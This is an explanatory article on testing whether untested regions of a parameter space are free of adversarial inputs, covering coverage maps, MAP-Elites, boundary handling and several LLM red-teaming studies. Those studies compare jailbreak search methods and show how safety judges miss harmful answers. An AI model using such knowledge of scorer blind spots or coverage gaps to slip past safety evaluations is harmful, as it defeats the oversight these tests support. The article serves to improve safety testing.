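# Testing whether an apparently safe region of a parameter space is free of adversarial inputs

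## Why a region with no known failures may still contain some

Search-based testing uses a program to find inputs that make a system fail. The program picks an input, runs the system on it, scores the output and uses the score to pick the next input, often thousands of times over. When the search ends, some parts of the range of possible inputs have recorded failures and others have none. The parts with none may well be safe, but it is also possible that the search barely sampled them or used a method that could not have found failures there.

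The inputs come from a generator with numerical parameters, such as camera angle or light level. The *parameter space* is the set of all combinations of values for those parameters. A tester usually excludes combinations that make no physical sense or never come up in use. The *feasible domain* is the part of the space that a search may visit. A *failure* is a combination of values at which the system gives an output that the test counts as wrong or harmful. Machine-learning researchers also call it an adversarial input.

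A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a test came to failing, so testers often compute a *margin*, a score that is positive where the system behaves correctly and zero or negative where it fails. For a ship's collision-avoidance software, the margin could be the closest distance to another vessel minus the smallest acceptable distance. A search can then move towards lower margins even while every test still passes. *D4+* (2025), a paper on adversarial driving manoeuvres, describes the same method, in which an optimiser tries to minimise a function that is negative at a counterexample.

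*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inputs that break ordinary software tend to cluster, more often in blocks or strips than as scattered points. A connected set of settings that all fail is called a *failure region*. Clustering helps a search, because a failing input usually has others near it. It also means that a single neglected patch can contain a whole failure region that tests outside the patch would not reveal.

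A *null result* is a completed search that found no failure. An *apparently safe region* is a part of the parameter space where no search has found a failure so far, but which may still contain one.

### A real parameter space: the poses of an object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) put 3D models of 30 objects (20 vehicles and 10 things found on streets, such as traffic lights) one at a time in front of a virtual camera. They varied six parameters, three for the object's position (horizontal, vertical and depth) and three for its rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). The feasible domain allowed every rotation but kept the object's centre inside the camera frame and within a fixed range of depths. A pose counted as a failure when Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, gave the object the wrong label.

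The classifier was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each of the 30 objects. But on poses drawn uniformly at random from the six-parameter space, under three levels of light, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%.

The 97% includes many poses in which the object was far away and small, and the correct answers came mostly from poses close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The percentage also depends on how they sampled the poses. They drew each of the six numbers uniformly, and a different way of representing rotations would weight the poses differently and give another percentage.

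Classifiers have improved since, though not evenly. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) cite a failure rate of 14.5% on random poses for EfficientNet, a later and stronger network. Those poses varied only in rotation, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 97%. They then gave other models a two-choice test on rotated objects, many in poses that EfficientNet had misclassified. The best pure vision network scored 70.1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, scored 97.7%, close to the 98.9% scored by people with unlimited time.

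If 97% of the poses in a space cause failures, almost any random pose will reveal one. Failures are much harder to find when they are rare.

### Four explanations for an empty region

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, mapped which prompts draw harmful answers from language models. One axis of the map was how indirectly a prompt makes its request, the other how much authority it claims. On the map for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they describe the area of highly indirect prompts as "largely unexplored or safe". Those are very different things for a region to be, and there are more than two possibilities:

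1. The search hardly went there.
2. The search went there, but its method could not find the failures.
3. The search met failures, but the scoring missed them.
4. There are no failures there.

A guided search that works as intended can be expected to undersample some regions, because once it finds failures, it concentrates its evaluations near them, where margins are low. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which a genetic search, which breeds new test cases from the best ones so far, clustered its evaluations in failure-prone regions. The experiment ran the search in three coordinate systems for the same task, and in one of them the search failed to reveal a second failure region near the edge of one angle's range. To check for undersampling, a tester can count the first search's recorded evaluations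 in each part of the space. Where there are few, the tester can then run a *restricted-domain search*, a new search whose feasible domain is only the apparently safe region.

More evaluations do not help if the search method cannot find the failures in the region. A search that follows gradients can stall where the margin is flat, and a grid can skip a region smaller than its spacing. Alcorn and colleagues compared three methods for finding poses that would produce a particular wrong label, using the same objects and target labels for each. Gradient descent with numerically estimated gradients succeeded in a median of 92% of trials, and random search in 78%. A third method, which took its gradients from a special renderer, succeeded in 32%, though they note that this figure is not directly comparable.

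In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on a very easy task, telling apart points from two separate boxes. Earlier work on this task had used projected gradient descent, a standard gradient-based attack, which they report finds failures only in spaces of more than 60 dimensions. Their own evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, also found failures at 20 dimensions. Someone testing at 20 dimensions with only the gradient method would have found no failures, even though the network had some.

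Munshi and colleagues report a similar result on GPT-OSS-20B. GCG, an attack that optimises a suffix to the prompt, filled 34.72% of the cells in their map and found no failures. Their own search filled 36.32% and found failures in 146 cells. This suggests that GCG missed failures in cells it had searched, but the two methods may have filled different cells, so GCG may have missed some of the failures because it never tested those cells.

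There are two ways to test whether a search is missing failures. The first is to search the same region with a different method. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) proposes sweeping a grid over a *slice* (a lower-dimensional part of the space, with the other directions fixed) and then running a gradient-guided search in the same slice. If only the grid finds failure regions, the gradients may be the problem. The second is to add a *planted failure*, one that the tester made on purpose, and check whether the search finds it. Repeated runs give an estimate of the *detection probability*, which is the chance that one run finds a failure region of a stated kind if one exists.

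Bad scoring is easier to overlook because the record of the search looks complete. The search tried the setting and the system misbehaved, but the log records a pass. Munshi and colleagues reran their search with an ordinary toxicity classifier in place of judges that covered ten kinds of harm. The share of filled cells barely changed, from 36.32% to 35.52%, but the number of cells with failures fell from 146 to 103. They explain that such a classifier struggles with harmful content in a neutral or technical tone. The scorer also steers the search, so the second run may never have reached some of the failures in the missing 43 cells. Planted failures help here too, provided that they go through the same scorer as everything else. Reading a sample of the outputs that passed also helps.

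The remaining explanation is that the region contains no failures. Searches that find none cannot establish this, no matter how many are run. A random sample can put an upper limit on how common failures are, and for some systems a mathematical proof can rule them out.

More than one of the four explanations can apply to the same apparently safe region. A search may test too few points in one part and be unable to detect failures in another, while the rest has no failures.

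### An invented example with three parameters

The following example is invented so that results can be checked against a known answer. A system's input is set by three parameters, each from 0 to 1, so the parameter space is a cube of side 1. A first search of 10,000 evaluations finds failures only where the first parameter exceeds 0.5. The other half of the cube appears safe, but only 300 of the evaluations, or 3%, were made there.

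The apparently safe region contains a failure region that the tester does not know about, a cube of side 0.06 in which every setting is a failure. Researchers who compare testing methods use very similar failure regions. Huang and colleagues describe simulations that place one at random in a unit hypercube, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) builds a block by picking a random point and extending it by the same length in every dimension.

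The cube's volume is 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.000216. The half that contains it has a volume of 0.5. So the cube takes up

p = 0.000216 / 0.5 = 0.000432,

or 0.0432% of the apparently safe region.

Suppose that the 300 evaluations had been independent draws, uniform over that half. One draw lands in the cube with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses the same model in one of its proofs, with each draw as an independent trial and a count of the draws until the first failure. For the example:

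(1 − 0.000432)^300 ≈ 0.88

(1 − 0.000432)^10,000 ≈ 0.013

Three hundred uniform evaluations would miss the cube with probability 88%, and would find nothing with probability 100% if the cube did not exist. Because a null result is nearly as likely with the cube as without it, it is very weak evidence that the cube is absent. Ten thousand uniform evaluations inside the same half would miss the cube with probability 1.3%, so a null result there would be strong evidence against a cube of this size.

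This result depends on the assumed size of the failure region, but the tester does not know how big the region is, or whether there is one. Halving the side of the cube to 0.03 cuts its volume to an eighth, and 10,000 uniform evaluations then miss it with probability 58%.

The 300 evaluations in the record came from a search that concentrated on the other half, so many of them probably lie just across the boundary from the known failures. If they all do, and the cube is somewhere else, the chance of missing it was 100%. The 88% figure assumes that the tester spread the same number of evaluations at random.

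### Not found, rare, and absent

When a search finds no failures, people confuse three claims: that no failure was found, that failures are rare, and that no failure exists. In the invented example, the first two are true of the apparently safe region, but the third and strongest is false.

"No failure was found" describes only the search that was run, and it can be true after as few as ten evaluations. Engineers call the search for a counterexample falsification. Even when it succeeds, it is not meant to find every failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the common methods usually cover a limited portion of the failure space.

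The claim that failures are rare in a region only has meaning once we specify how settings are drawn from it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding a failure. In the example, failures make up 0.0432% of uniform draws, which most people would call rare. The 300 evaluations did not show this, because a confidence bound needs a random sample and the first search did not draw one.

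The claim that a region contains no failures covers every setting in it, including those nobody tried. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish testing, which checks whether a system satisfies a property on a finite selection of parameter values and inputs, from verification, which proves that it does so on all of them. They make clear that falsification does not provide such a proof. Yet they also write that a system is "deemed safe" if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability stays under a threshold. This is probably a fair description of practice, but "safe" then means either that no failures were found or that failures are estimated to be rare, and readers will easily take it to mean that none exist.

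A low failure rate does not show that a region contains no failures. Madan and colleagues trained toy networks that classified more than 99% of fresh random test points correctly. But when an evolutionary search started from a correctly classified point and explored its surroundings, it found a failure almost every time, except when the training sets were very large. A low failure rate may be enough if inputs arrive at random, but someone looking for a failure does not sample at random and needs only one small region that contains one.

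Even the strongest safety claim covers only the inputs that the parameter space can describe. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests models that grade the steps of a written argument, and sorts its attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by kind and size. The paper acknowledges that such a grid does not cover the space of possible arguments. Similarly, a proof of safety over all six pose parameters of one school bus, against one plain background, would not extend to a bus with different paint.

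## Reading the first search: which regions were tested and which were not

A search program usually logs the parameter values, margin and verdict for each evaluation. With ten thousand evaluations, it is hard to tell from the log which regions the search tested. A tester can make this visible by dividing the parameter space into cells, assigning each evaluation to its cell and drawing the result as a map.

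### From a log to a map

In the invented example, cutting each of the three axes into ten equal parts gives 1,000 cells, each a cube of side 0.1. Multiplying each parameter by ten and rounding down gives the cell for a setting, so (0.37, 0.82, 0.05) is in cell (3, 8, 0). *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of formula in a tool that tests image classifiers and self-driving software.

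For each cell, the tester writes down how many evaluations fell in it and the lowest margin among them. Four cells from the invented log might look like this:

| Cell | Evaluations | Lowest margin | Mark on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2, 4) | 212 | −0.31 | failure |
| (4, 2, 4) | 9 | 0.02 | no failure found, but close |
| (3, 8, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | no failure found in one test |
| (1, 7, 3) | 0 | none | not tested |

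The system comfortably passed the only test in cell (3, 8, 0). The hidden failure region lies in cell (1, 7, 3), which had no tests. A map with one colour for failures and another for everything else would show these two cells in the same colour. Untested cells need their own colour, and they shouldn't get a default margin, because anyone using the map later could mistake it for a measurement.

Suppose 260 of the 300 evaluations in the apparently safe half fall in the layer next to the known failures, where the first parameter is between 0.4 and 0.5. That layer has 100 cells, and the search reached 90 of them. The other 40 evaluations fall in 40 different cells out of the remaining 400. *Coverage*, the share of cells that received at least one evaluation, is 130 out of 500, or 26%, for the whole half, but only 10% outside that layer.

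These percentages depend on the size of the cells, so a coverage figure means very little without the cell size. If the tester treated the whole half as one cell, coverage would be 100%. With cells of side 0.05, the half would contain 4,000 cells, and 300 evaluations could reach at most 7.5% of them.

One evaluation isn't enough to show that a cell is free of adversarial inputs, either. The hidden cube has a side of 0.06 and fills 21.6% of cell (1, 7, 3). A single random evaluation there would miss the cube 78% of the time, and ten would all miss it 9% of the time. The map therefore needs to include the number of evaluations in each cell as well as the scores.

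In DeepHyperion, the map starts with no cells and grows whenever an input lands outside its current range. After inputs at (2, 3) and (5, 1), for example, it is a rectangle of 12 cells. This is convenient when nobody knows in advance how far the measured properties range. But the map leaves out anything beyond the most extreme inputs so far, so its coverage can look better than it is. If the tester knows the feasible domain, the map should span all of it from the start.

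### Why evaluations pile up, and how an archive spreads them

An optimiser concentrates its tests near known failures because it keeps making small changes to the settings with the lowest margins so far. This works if good settings, meaning those with low margins, have better ones nearby. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that it fails when the path to a better area leads through a worse one. Many evolutionary searches try to keep their candidates diverse, but Mouret and Clune write that search algorithms still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

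Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with the best solution found in each cell. When the aim is to find failures, "best" means the input with the lowest margin. The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose the properties that form the axes of the map, and divide them into cells.
2. Evaluate a batch of random inputs and put each in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep the one with the lowest margin.
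3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its input and change the copy slightly.
4. Evaluate the changed input and work out which cell it belongs to. Store it there if the cell is empty or if the current occupant has a higher margin.
5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The random choice in step 3 spreads the search across cells, because a cell where the system did well is as likely to supply the next parent as a cell with a failure. Each input is also compared only with others in its own cell, so a mild result in a rarely searched region is kept and the search can continue from there.

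Zohdinasab and colleagues applied this method to testing neural networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits, one of their maps had an axis for how bold the digit was and another for how broken its lines were. Their margin was the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. They found that the existing test generators ignored parts of the map and exposed failures only in a narrow region of it.

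MAP-Elites can also leave cells empty. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may be empty because no input can have that combination of properties, as in their example of a robot whose height and weight conflict with physical laws, or because such an input exists and the search failed to produce it. The map does not show which reason applies to a given empty cell.

In the invented example, the tester can resolve this easily because the axes are the parameters themselves, so the tester can test any cell by choosing a setting inside it. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary in such cases. It is useful when the axes are properties that the tester can measure only after making the input, such as how indirect a prompt's request is.

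An archive can't replace the log. It holds one input per cell, and the basic version doesn't record how many others the search tried there, so a cell evaluated once looks the same as one evaluated 500 times.

### Two searches of the same model

*Manifold of Failure* (February 2026) shows how much a map depends on the search that produced it. Munshi and colleagues used a 25 × 25 grid (625 cells) with indirectness and claimed authority as its axes. A language model scored each prompt on both axes to determine its cell. Each search method was limited to 15,000 queries.

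Two judge models scored the answers for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores counted. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse, which is the opposite of a margin. A cell counts as a failure if its worst score is above 0.5.

The searches on GPT-OSS-20B included PAIR, which uses one language model to refine prompts for another over several rounds, and TAP, which explores a tree of prompts and prunes the unpromising branches.

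| Search | Filled cells (of 625) | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells above 0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.97 |
| TAP | 160 | 68 | 42.5% | 1.00 |
| GCG | 217 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18.5% | 1.00 |

MAP-Elites left 398 cells empty. PAIR filled 395 cells, at most 227 of which MAP-Elites had also filled, so PAIR reached at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty. Munshi and colleagues interpret the low coverage as a sign that large parts of the space "resist" the ways in which MAP-Elites changes prompts. That seems right, but it is a limitation of the search, since PAIR found suitable prompts for many of those cells.

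PAIR had far higher coverage than MAP-Elites but found failures in only 73 cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 146. At least 73 cells therefore have a known failure that is missing from PAIR's map. Someone who had only that map would count those cells as apparently safe.

As with GCG, the totals don't show how many of those cells PAIR tested. Finding out would require comparing the two maps cell by cell.

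A low score depends on how the cell was searched, because one cell can hold an enormous number of different prompts and its score comes from the worst one tried. More searching can raise that score but can't lower it, since the archive replaces a prompt only with one that scores higher. PAIR may also have made fewer attempts per cell. If every query counted towards the map, it averaged 38 queries per filled cell, and MAP-Elites averaged 66. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from this gap in queries, though Munshi and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites tends to search the most informative regions.

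The paper's tables are a better source for coverage figures than its abstract. The abstract gives coverage of "up to 63%", which matches the 63.04% for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, but the table has a higher figure of 72.32% for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. One entry in the tables also looks wrong. GCG's coverage on Llama-3-8B is listed as 7.20%, which is 45 cells, but the same row lists 173 cells above 0.5. By the paper's definitions, every cell above 0.5 is filled, so these two numbers can't both be right.

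### A ceiling at exactly 0.50

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 452 cells, PAIR filled 366, and TAP filled 188. The highest score each method found was exactly 0.50. Munshi and colleagues conclude that the model is strongly robust and call this the ideal outcome from a safety perspective.

There is a fair case for that. Three different searches found no score above 0.50, and MAP-Elites covered more of the map than it did on either of the other models. Scores can go higher, since responses from both other models scored 1.00.

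The mean across the filled cells was 0.47, just under the ceiling, but a clearly safe model should score much lower. Some cells on GPT-OSS-20B scored between 0 and 0.2, so the scale leaves room to score harmless answers lower. Munshi and colleagues describe GPT-5-Mini's behaviour as consistent, moderate-level refusals. The judges may have given a middling score to the way this model refuses, whatever the prompt.

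A peak of exactly 0.50 is suspicious too. Each judge returns a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score for each kind of harm. If the scoring averages two numbers, a 1 and a 0 would give exactly 0.50. This explanation is a guess, and Munshi and colleagues don't offer it. But GCG also peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where three other searches reached 1.00, so in that case the ceiling clearly didn't mean there was nothing above it.

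The verdict also depends on counting only scores above 0.5 as failures, so that a cell at 0.50 counts as safe. If the rule had been "0.5 or more", every cell at the ceiling would have counted as a failure.

The three searches used the same scoring, so agreement between them can't resolve this. Resolving it requires checking the scorer, either by reading some of the answers that scored 0.50 or by giving the judges plainly harmful and plainly harmless answers in GPT-5-Mini's style.

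Munshi and colleagues acknowledge some of this in their limitations, writing that the two judge models may introduce systematic biases and that human validation is an important next step. They also note that two axes lose information, that 15,000 queries may not fully explore the models with lower coverage, and that they tested only single-turn exchanges.

GPT-5-Mini is probably more robust than the other two models, since MAP-Elites found no score above 0.50 in the 452 cells it tested, while both other models had scores of 1.00. But MAP-Elites tested nothing in the remaining 173 cells, so the data don't show that GPT-5-Mini is uniformly safe.

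### Blank cells that pass for safe ones

In *Manifold of Failure*, white means safe on the heatmaps but unexplored on the maps of failing cells. A reader who applies the heatmap meaning to the maps of failing cells will mistake untested cells for safe ones.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) is a red-teaming study that ran a version of MAP-Elites on four language models and sorted prompts by three properties into 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. Its heatmap uses the same colour for untested and refused regions, describing dark regions as "unexplored or consistently refused". The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%), so a reader who confuses the two could misjudge most of the space.

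Coverage stopped growing after about 20 of the 30 generations, and Mitra concludes from this that the budget was sufficient for such a compact space. The plateau is weak evidence for that, because 180 cells were still empty. Some of them may be impossible to fill, but the plateau doesn't distinguish those from cells that this search failed to reach.

A cell on the map with many evaluations may have had only an undirected search, as Mitra's results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate. The judge looked for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and higher scores for compliance. Claude's best score was 0.4 for every attack strategy. Mitra explains that no cell was then meaningfully better than any other. The search could still try new prompts, but the scores no longer helped it choose between them.

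Mitra does not claim that Claude is unattackable at larger scale. In a manual check of 50 responses across all models, the judge's error rate was about 12%, and most of the errors made a model look safer than it was.

A map of the tested regions adds little when a search is very short. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulated economy in which a central planner competes with two kinds of market. A red-team program looks for conditions under which the planner does worse than the stronger market. It can adjust ten stress parameters between 0 and 1, including data noise and attacks on logistics. In each of five simulated worlds, the program followed a single path of eighteen steps and found no such conditions.

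Fernández Salguero writes that these steps "cover a negligible fraction of the space". Even cutting each of the ten axes only in half gives 2^10 = 1,024 cells, and eighteen evaluations can reach fewer than 2% of them. Yet the program's output includes the flag "ADAPTIVE_RED_TEAM_CANNOT_BREAK_SYSTEM". Fernández Salguero proposes "NO_REVERSAL_FOUND_UNDER_SEARCH_BUDGET" instead, which is a good label for apparently safe cells in general.

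In the world with reduced supply capacity, the planner's loss reached 95.68% of the market's under the least favourable weighting of the outcomes. The ranking would flip above 100%. Another 100 simulated worlds with random stress settings reached at most 90.91%. A tester with the budget to extend this short search should therefore start with the supply shortage. This priority is clear only because the log recorded the worst score as well as the verdict.

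### Choosing which regions to retest

Few testers can search every doubtful cell thoroughly a second time. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) addresses a similar problem for robots and self-driving software, where tests on the real system are expensive. Its method combines a few of those tests with many cheap ones on a stand-in, such as a simulator.

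In each round, the method groups the scenarios tested so far into clusters. It then looks for candidates that would extend the tested area, mostly those far from every cluster or between clusters, and keeps those whose predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. Finally, it divides these into groups and tests one from the middle of each, so that a batch doesn't consist of near-copies.

Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Their "coverage" is the average distance between the failures found, so it measures how spread out the failures are, not the share of cells visited.

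| Version | Rate of failures found | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Exploration only | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| No exploration | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| No exploration and no grouping | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Choosing tests only by their distance from earlier ones gave the widest spread but fewer than half as many failures as the full method. Choosing them only by predicted risk found the most failures, but these were close together. Finding another failure near the known ones helps very little if someone wants to know about a neglected region.

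In an apparently safe region, the tester should use predicted risk to decide which cells to test first, but not to rule any out. This changes the method of Parashar and colleagues, who drop candidates with a low predicted risk. Dropping them suits their goal of finding many different failures, but the predictions come from earlier tests, and a neglected region has had hardly any. An isolated failure region like the hidden cube may not show up in the margins around it.

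That gives the following rule:

1. Set a minimum number of evaluations per cell, based on the smallest failure region worth finding.
2. List every cell in the apparently safe region that falls short of it. Add the cells where scores were flat, because the search had nothing to follow there.
3. Spend part of the budget on the listed cells with the highest predicted risk, such as those next to known failures or with margins near zero. Spread the choices out.
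4. Spend the rest on listed cells that show no sign of risk, starting with those farthest from any earlier evaluation.

"Farthest" assumes that nearby settings behave alike in the chosen coordinates. Parashar and colleagues list the same assumption among their limitations.

In the invented example, a minimum of ten random evaluations per cell would give about a 90% chance of finding the hidden cube, whether it lies inside one cell or across several. Cell (4, 2, 4) is one evaluation short of the minimum and has a margin of 0.02, so it belongs to the risky group. Cell (1, 7, 3) has no evaluations and no failures nearby, so only step 4 would select it. The 400 cells away from the boundary would need 3,960 more evaluations to all reach the minimum, about 40% of the number used in the first search. If the tester can run that many, the next step is a restricted-domain search of those cells.

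## Searching again inside the region in doubt

A restricted-domain search can use the same program as the first search, with tighter limits on the parameters. The tighter limits cause problems of their own, because known failures lie just outside them and the optimizer keeps proposing settings that cross them. Before running anything, the tester should settle four things in this order:

1. The bounds of the new feasible domain.
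2. What happens to a candidate setting that falls outside them.
3. The optimizer and its starting points.
4. The budget and the rule for stopping.

The system under test also has to stay the same throughout. In one toy network, Madan and colleagues' evolutionary search found a failure near only 14% of its starting points on average. When they retrained the network on the same data from different initial weights, the average rose to 99%. A null result for one version of a network is therefore very weak evidence about a retrained version.

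### Setting the bounds

The simplest domain is a box, with a minimum and a maximum for each parameter. If the apparently safe region has a more complicated shape, the tester can cover it with several boxes, or draw one large box and exclude the parts that contain known failures.

The box should reach slightly into the known failures. Suppose the first search recorded its last pass at a camera angle of 38° and its first failure at 41°. A new box that ends at 38° would leave three degrees that neither search examined. The overlap also gives the tester a free check. The new search ought to find failures in that strip, and if it doesn't, something has probably changed since the first search, such as the scorer or the code that sets the parameters. (Planted failures are a more thorough version of this check.)

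The overlap should be thin, because a guided search will move directly toward it. The search should list failures in the overlap separately and continue after finding one.

A new failure just inside the border of the apparently safe region may belong to a failure region that is already known. If the known failures start at 41° and the new search finds one at 39°, the known region may extend two degrees further than recorded. To check, the tester can run the system at several settings along the straight line between the new failure and the nearest old one. If all of them fail, the two almost certainly belong to the same failure region. If some pass, the new failure may be separate, or the known region may curve around the safe settings, and finding out which takes more sampling. An extension still matters because it means the safe region is smaller than it looked, but it is not evidence either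 way about the interior, which the first search neglected.

### Keeping the search inside the bounds

Optimizers often propose settings outside the box, and they do so more often as the number of parameters grows. If each parameter independently has a 20% chance of falling out of range, a candidate with n parameters is outside the box with probability 1 − 0.8^n, which is 49% for three parameters and 89% for ten. The same formula gives the share of the box where at least one parameter is in the top or bottom tenth of its range, so what happens near the border affects a large part of the space.

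Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being constrained*, argue that nobody can reproduce a search unless its description specifies how it handles candidates outside the domain, even when the domain is a plain box. They cite strong versions of differential evolution, a method that combines old candidates into new ones, in which up to 93% of the generated points fell outside. They ask whether the optimizer or the correction of those points then determines where the search goes. A tester should therefore log the share of candidates that were corrected.

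*Rejection* discards a candidate that falls outside the box and draws another. It works well with few parameters, but near a corner of the box most draws are rejected. *Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (2021) allows 100 attempts and then moves the candidate to the border, so a search that rejects many candidates can become a different kind of search without the tester noticing.

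A cruder form of rejection gives every candidate outside the box the same infinitely bad score. Vermetten, López-Ibáñez and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems*, tested this on CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimizer. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. It can still work when a few candidates score infinity, but when most do, they all tie and the ranking no longer shows which direction is better. In 20 dimensions, with random starting points, almost every candidate was outside the box in some runs.

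*Clipping* moves each out-of-range number to the nearest bound, a rule that *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019) calls saturation. In a box where every parameter runs from 0 to 1, (0.4, 1.2, 0.3) becomes (0.4, 1, 0.3). The evaluations then pile up on the border. If the search is centred 0.05 from one face and its steps have a standard deviation of 0.1, 31% of the candidates cross that face and end up exactly on it. Many of the logged evaluations therefore test only a surface, which has no volume. Clipping can also break the map of cells, because multiplying 1 by ten and rounding down gives cell 10, and the cells only go up to 9.

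*A penalty* lets the optimizer keep its candidate but worsens the score. In the version that *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) describes, the program evaluates the nearest setting inside the box and adds an amount that depends on the distance to it. The size of that amount is hard to choose. In the invented example, the margins in the four sample cells run from −0.31 to 0.64. With a penalty of 100 times the distance, a candidate 0.01 outside the box gets an extra 1, which is more than that whole range. The optimizer then ranks outside candidates almost entirely by distance rather than by how badly the system did. With a penalty of 0.1 times the distance, the added amount does little to bring the search back inside the box.

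A worse mistake with penalties is to judge pass or fail by the penalised score. If the system fails at the border with a margin of −0.31 and the penalty is 1, the score is 0.69, which looks like a comfortable pass. The log needs to include the proposed setting, the setting actually tested and the unpenalised margin.

With *rescaling*, the optimizer varies a number u that can take any value, and a formula converts u into a valid setting. For a parameter between 0 and 0.5, one such formula is x = 0.5 / (1 + e^(−u)). No candidate can leave the box, but the formula compresses distances near the edges. At x = 0.495, the same small change in u moves the setting about 25 times less than at x = 0.25. A search that rescales this way can stall before it reaches an extreme setting such as the lowest light level, where failures are quite likely. Other conversions distort less. *Quantifying the Impact*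 reports that the Python and C implementations of CMA-ES use one by default that folds distant values back into range.

Doing nothing is usually the worst option. An older benchmark returned real scores for points outside the box, and on one of its functions, a simple slope, CMA-ES "solved" the problem by walking out of the domain. Vermetten and colleagues compared six strategies on a version that forbids this. Over the whole set of 24 functions, clipping beat doing nothing, by more in 20 dimensions than in 5, though not on every function. The strategies that corrected candidates differed little from each other. The ones that threw candidates far from where the optimizer had aimed, by redrawing them uniformly or wrapping them to the opposite side, generally did worse. (Wrapping is still right for an angle that goes all the way round, since 359° and 1° are neighbours.)

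*The CMA Evolution Strategy* nevertheless advises against simple clipping, because it violates CMA-ES's assumptions about how candidates spread. The two sources can both be right, since Vermetten and colleagues measured how quickly a search reaches the best point, and clipping can do well at that while leaving the interior thinly tested. For a search meant to examine a neglected interior, redrawing candidates or reflecting them back off the border seems safer.

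### Choosing an optimizer and starting points

Madan and colleagues used CMA-ES to search realistic images, a method they call CMA-Search. They trained classifiers on about half a million images rendered from 3D objects. Ten numbers described the camera: one for the field of view, and three each for its position, the point it looked at and its upward direction. Starting from a correctly classified image, the search varied these numbers until the classifier made a mistake or 15 iterations had passed.

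For ResNet18, a standard image network, the search found a failure from 71% of its starting points, with an average change in camera position of 1.83%. The rate was 85% for ViT, an early vision transformer, and 45% for a network designed to tolerate small shifts of the image. When the search varied the lighting instead, the rate for ResNet18 was 42%.

These rates are weak evidence of a powerful search, because ResNet18 was right on only 75% of fresh images from the same range, so ten random draws would include at least one failure 94% of the time. It is more striking how close the failures were to images that the network got right. A search of an apparently safe region has to find rare failures, and the results on these images don't show that CMA-Search can do so.

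Madan and colleagues chose CMA-ES because gradient descent through a differentiable renderer, one that can compute how each parameter affects the image, struggled in so few dimensions. A likely reason is that small changes to ten camera parameters have little combined effect, while small changes to thousands of pixel values can add up to a large one. The search therefore has to move further, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to what happens far away.

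They give no figures for those gradient runs, and the low dimension may not be the whole explanation. Gradient search worked well for Alcorn and colleagues with only six parameters, except when the gradients came from a renderer, so the renderer's gradients may be part of the problem. A tester who has the resources to try both kinds of optimizer will learn more from doing so than from a rule about dimensions.

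The published pseudocode for CMA-Search would also need changes before anyone used it on a restricted domain:

- It has no step that enforces bounds, although Madan and colleagues state that their constraints keep the search within the training range.
- It starts with the same spread in every parameter. The field of view runs from 35 to 100 and each component of the upward direction from −1 to 1, so a spread of 1 covers 1.5% of one range and half of the other. Unless the code rescales the parameters first, the search barely tests one and jumps wildly in the other. Stretching every range to run from 0 to 1 fixes this.
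- It stops at the first failure. That is enough to show that the region isn't free of failures, but not to find out how many failure regions it contains.

CMA-Search explores the neighbourhood of its starting point, so a run that finds nothing is evidence only about that neighbourhood. The starting points therefore have to be spread over the whole box, in neglected cells as well as risky ones. Near a face of the box, a smaller initial step keeps more of the first batch inside the box but also makes the search more local.

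### Fixing the budget and the stopping rule

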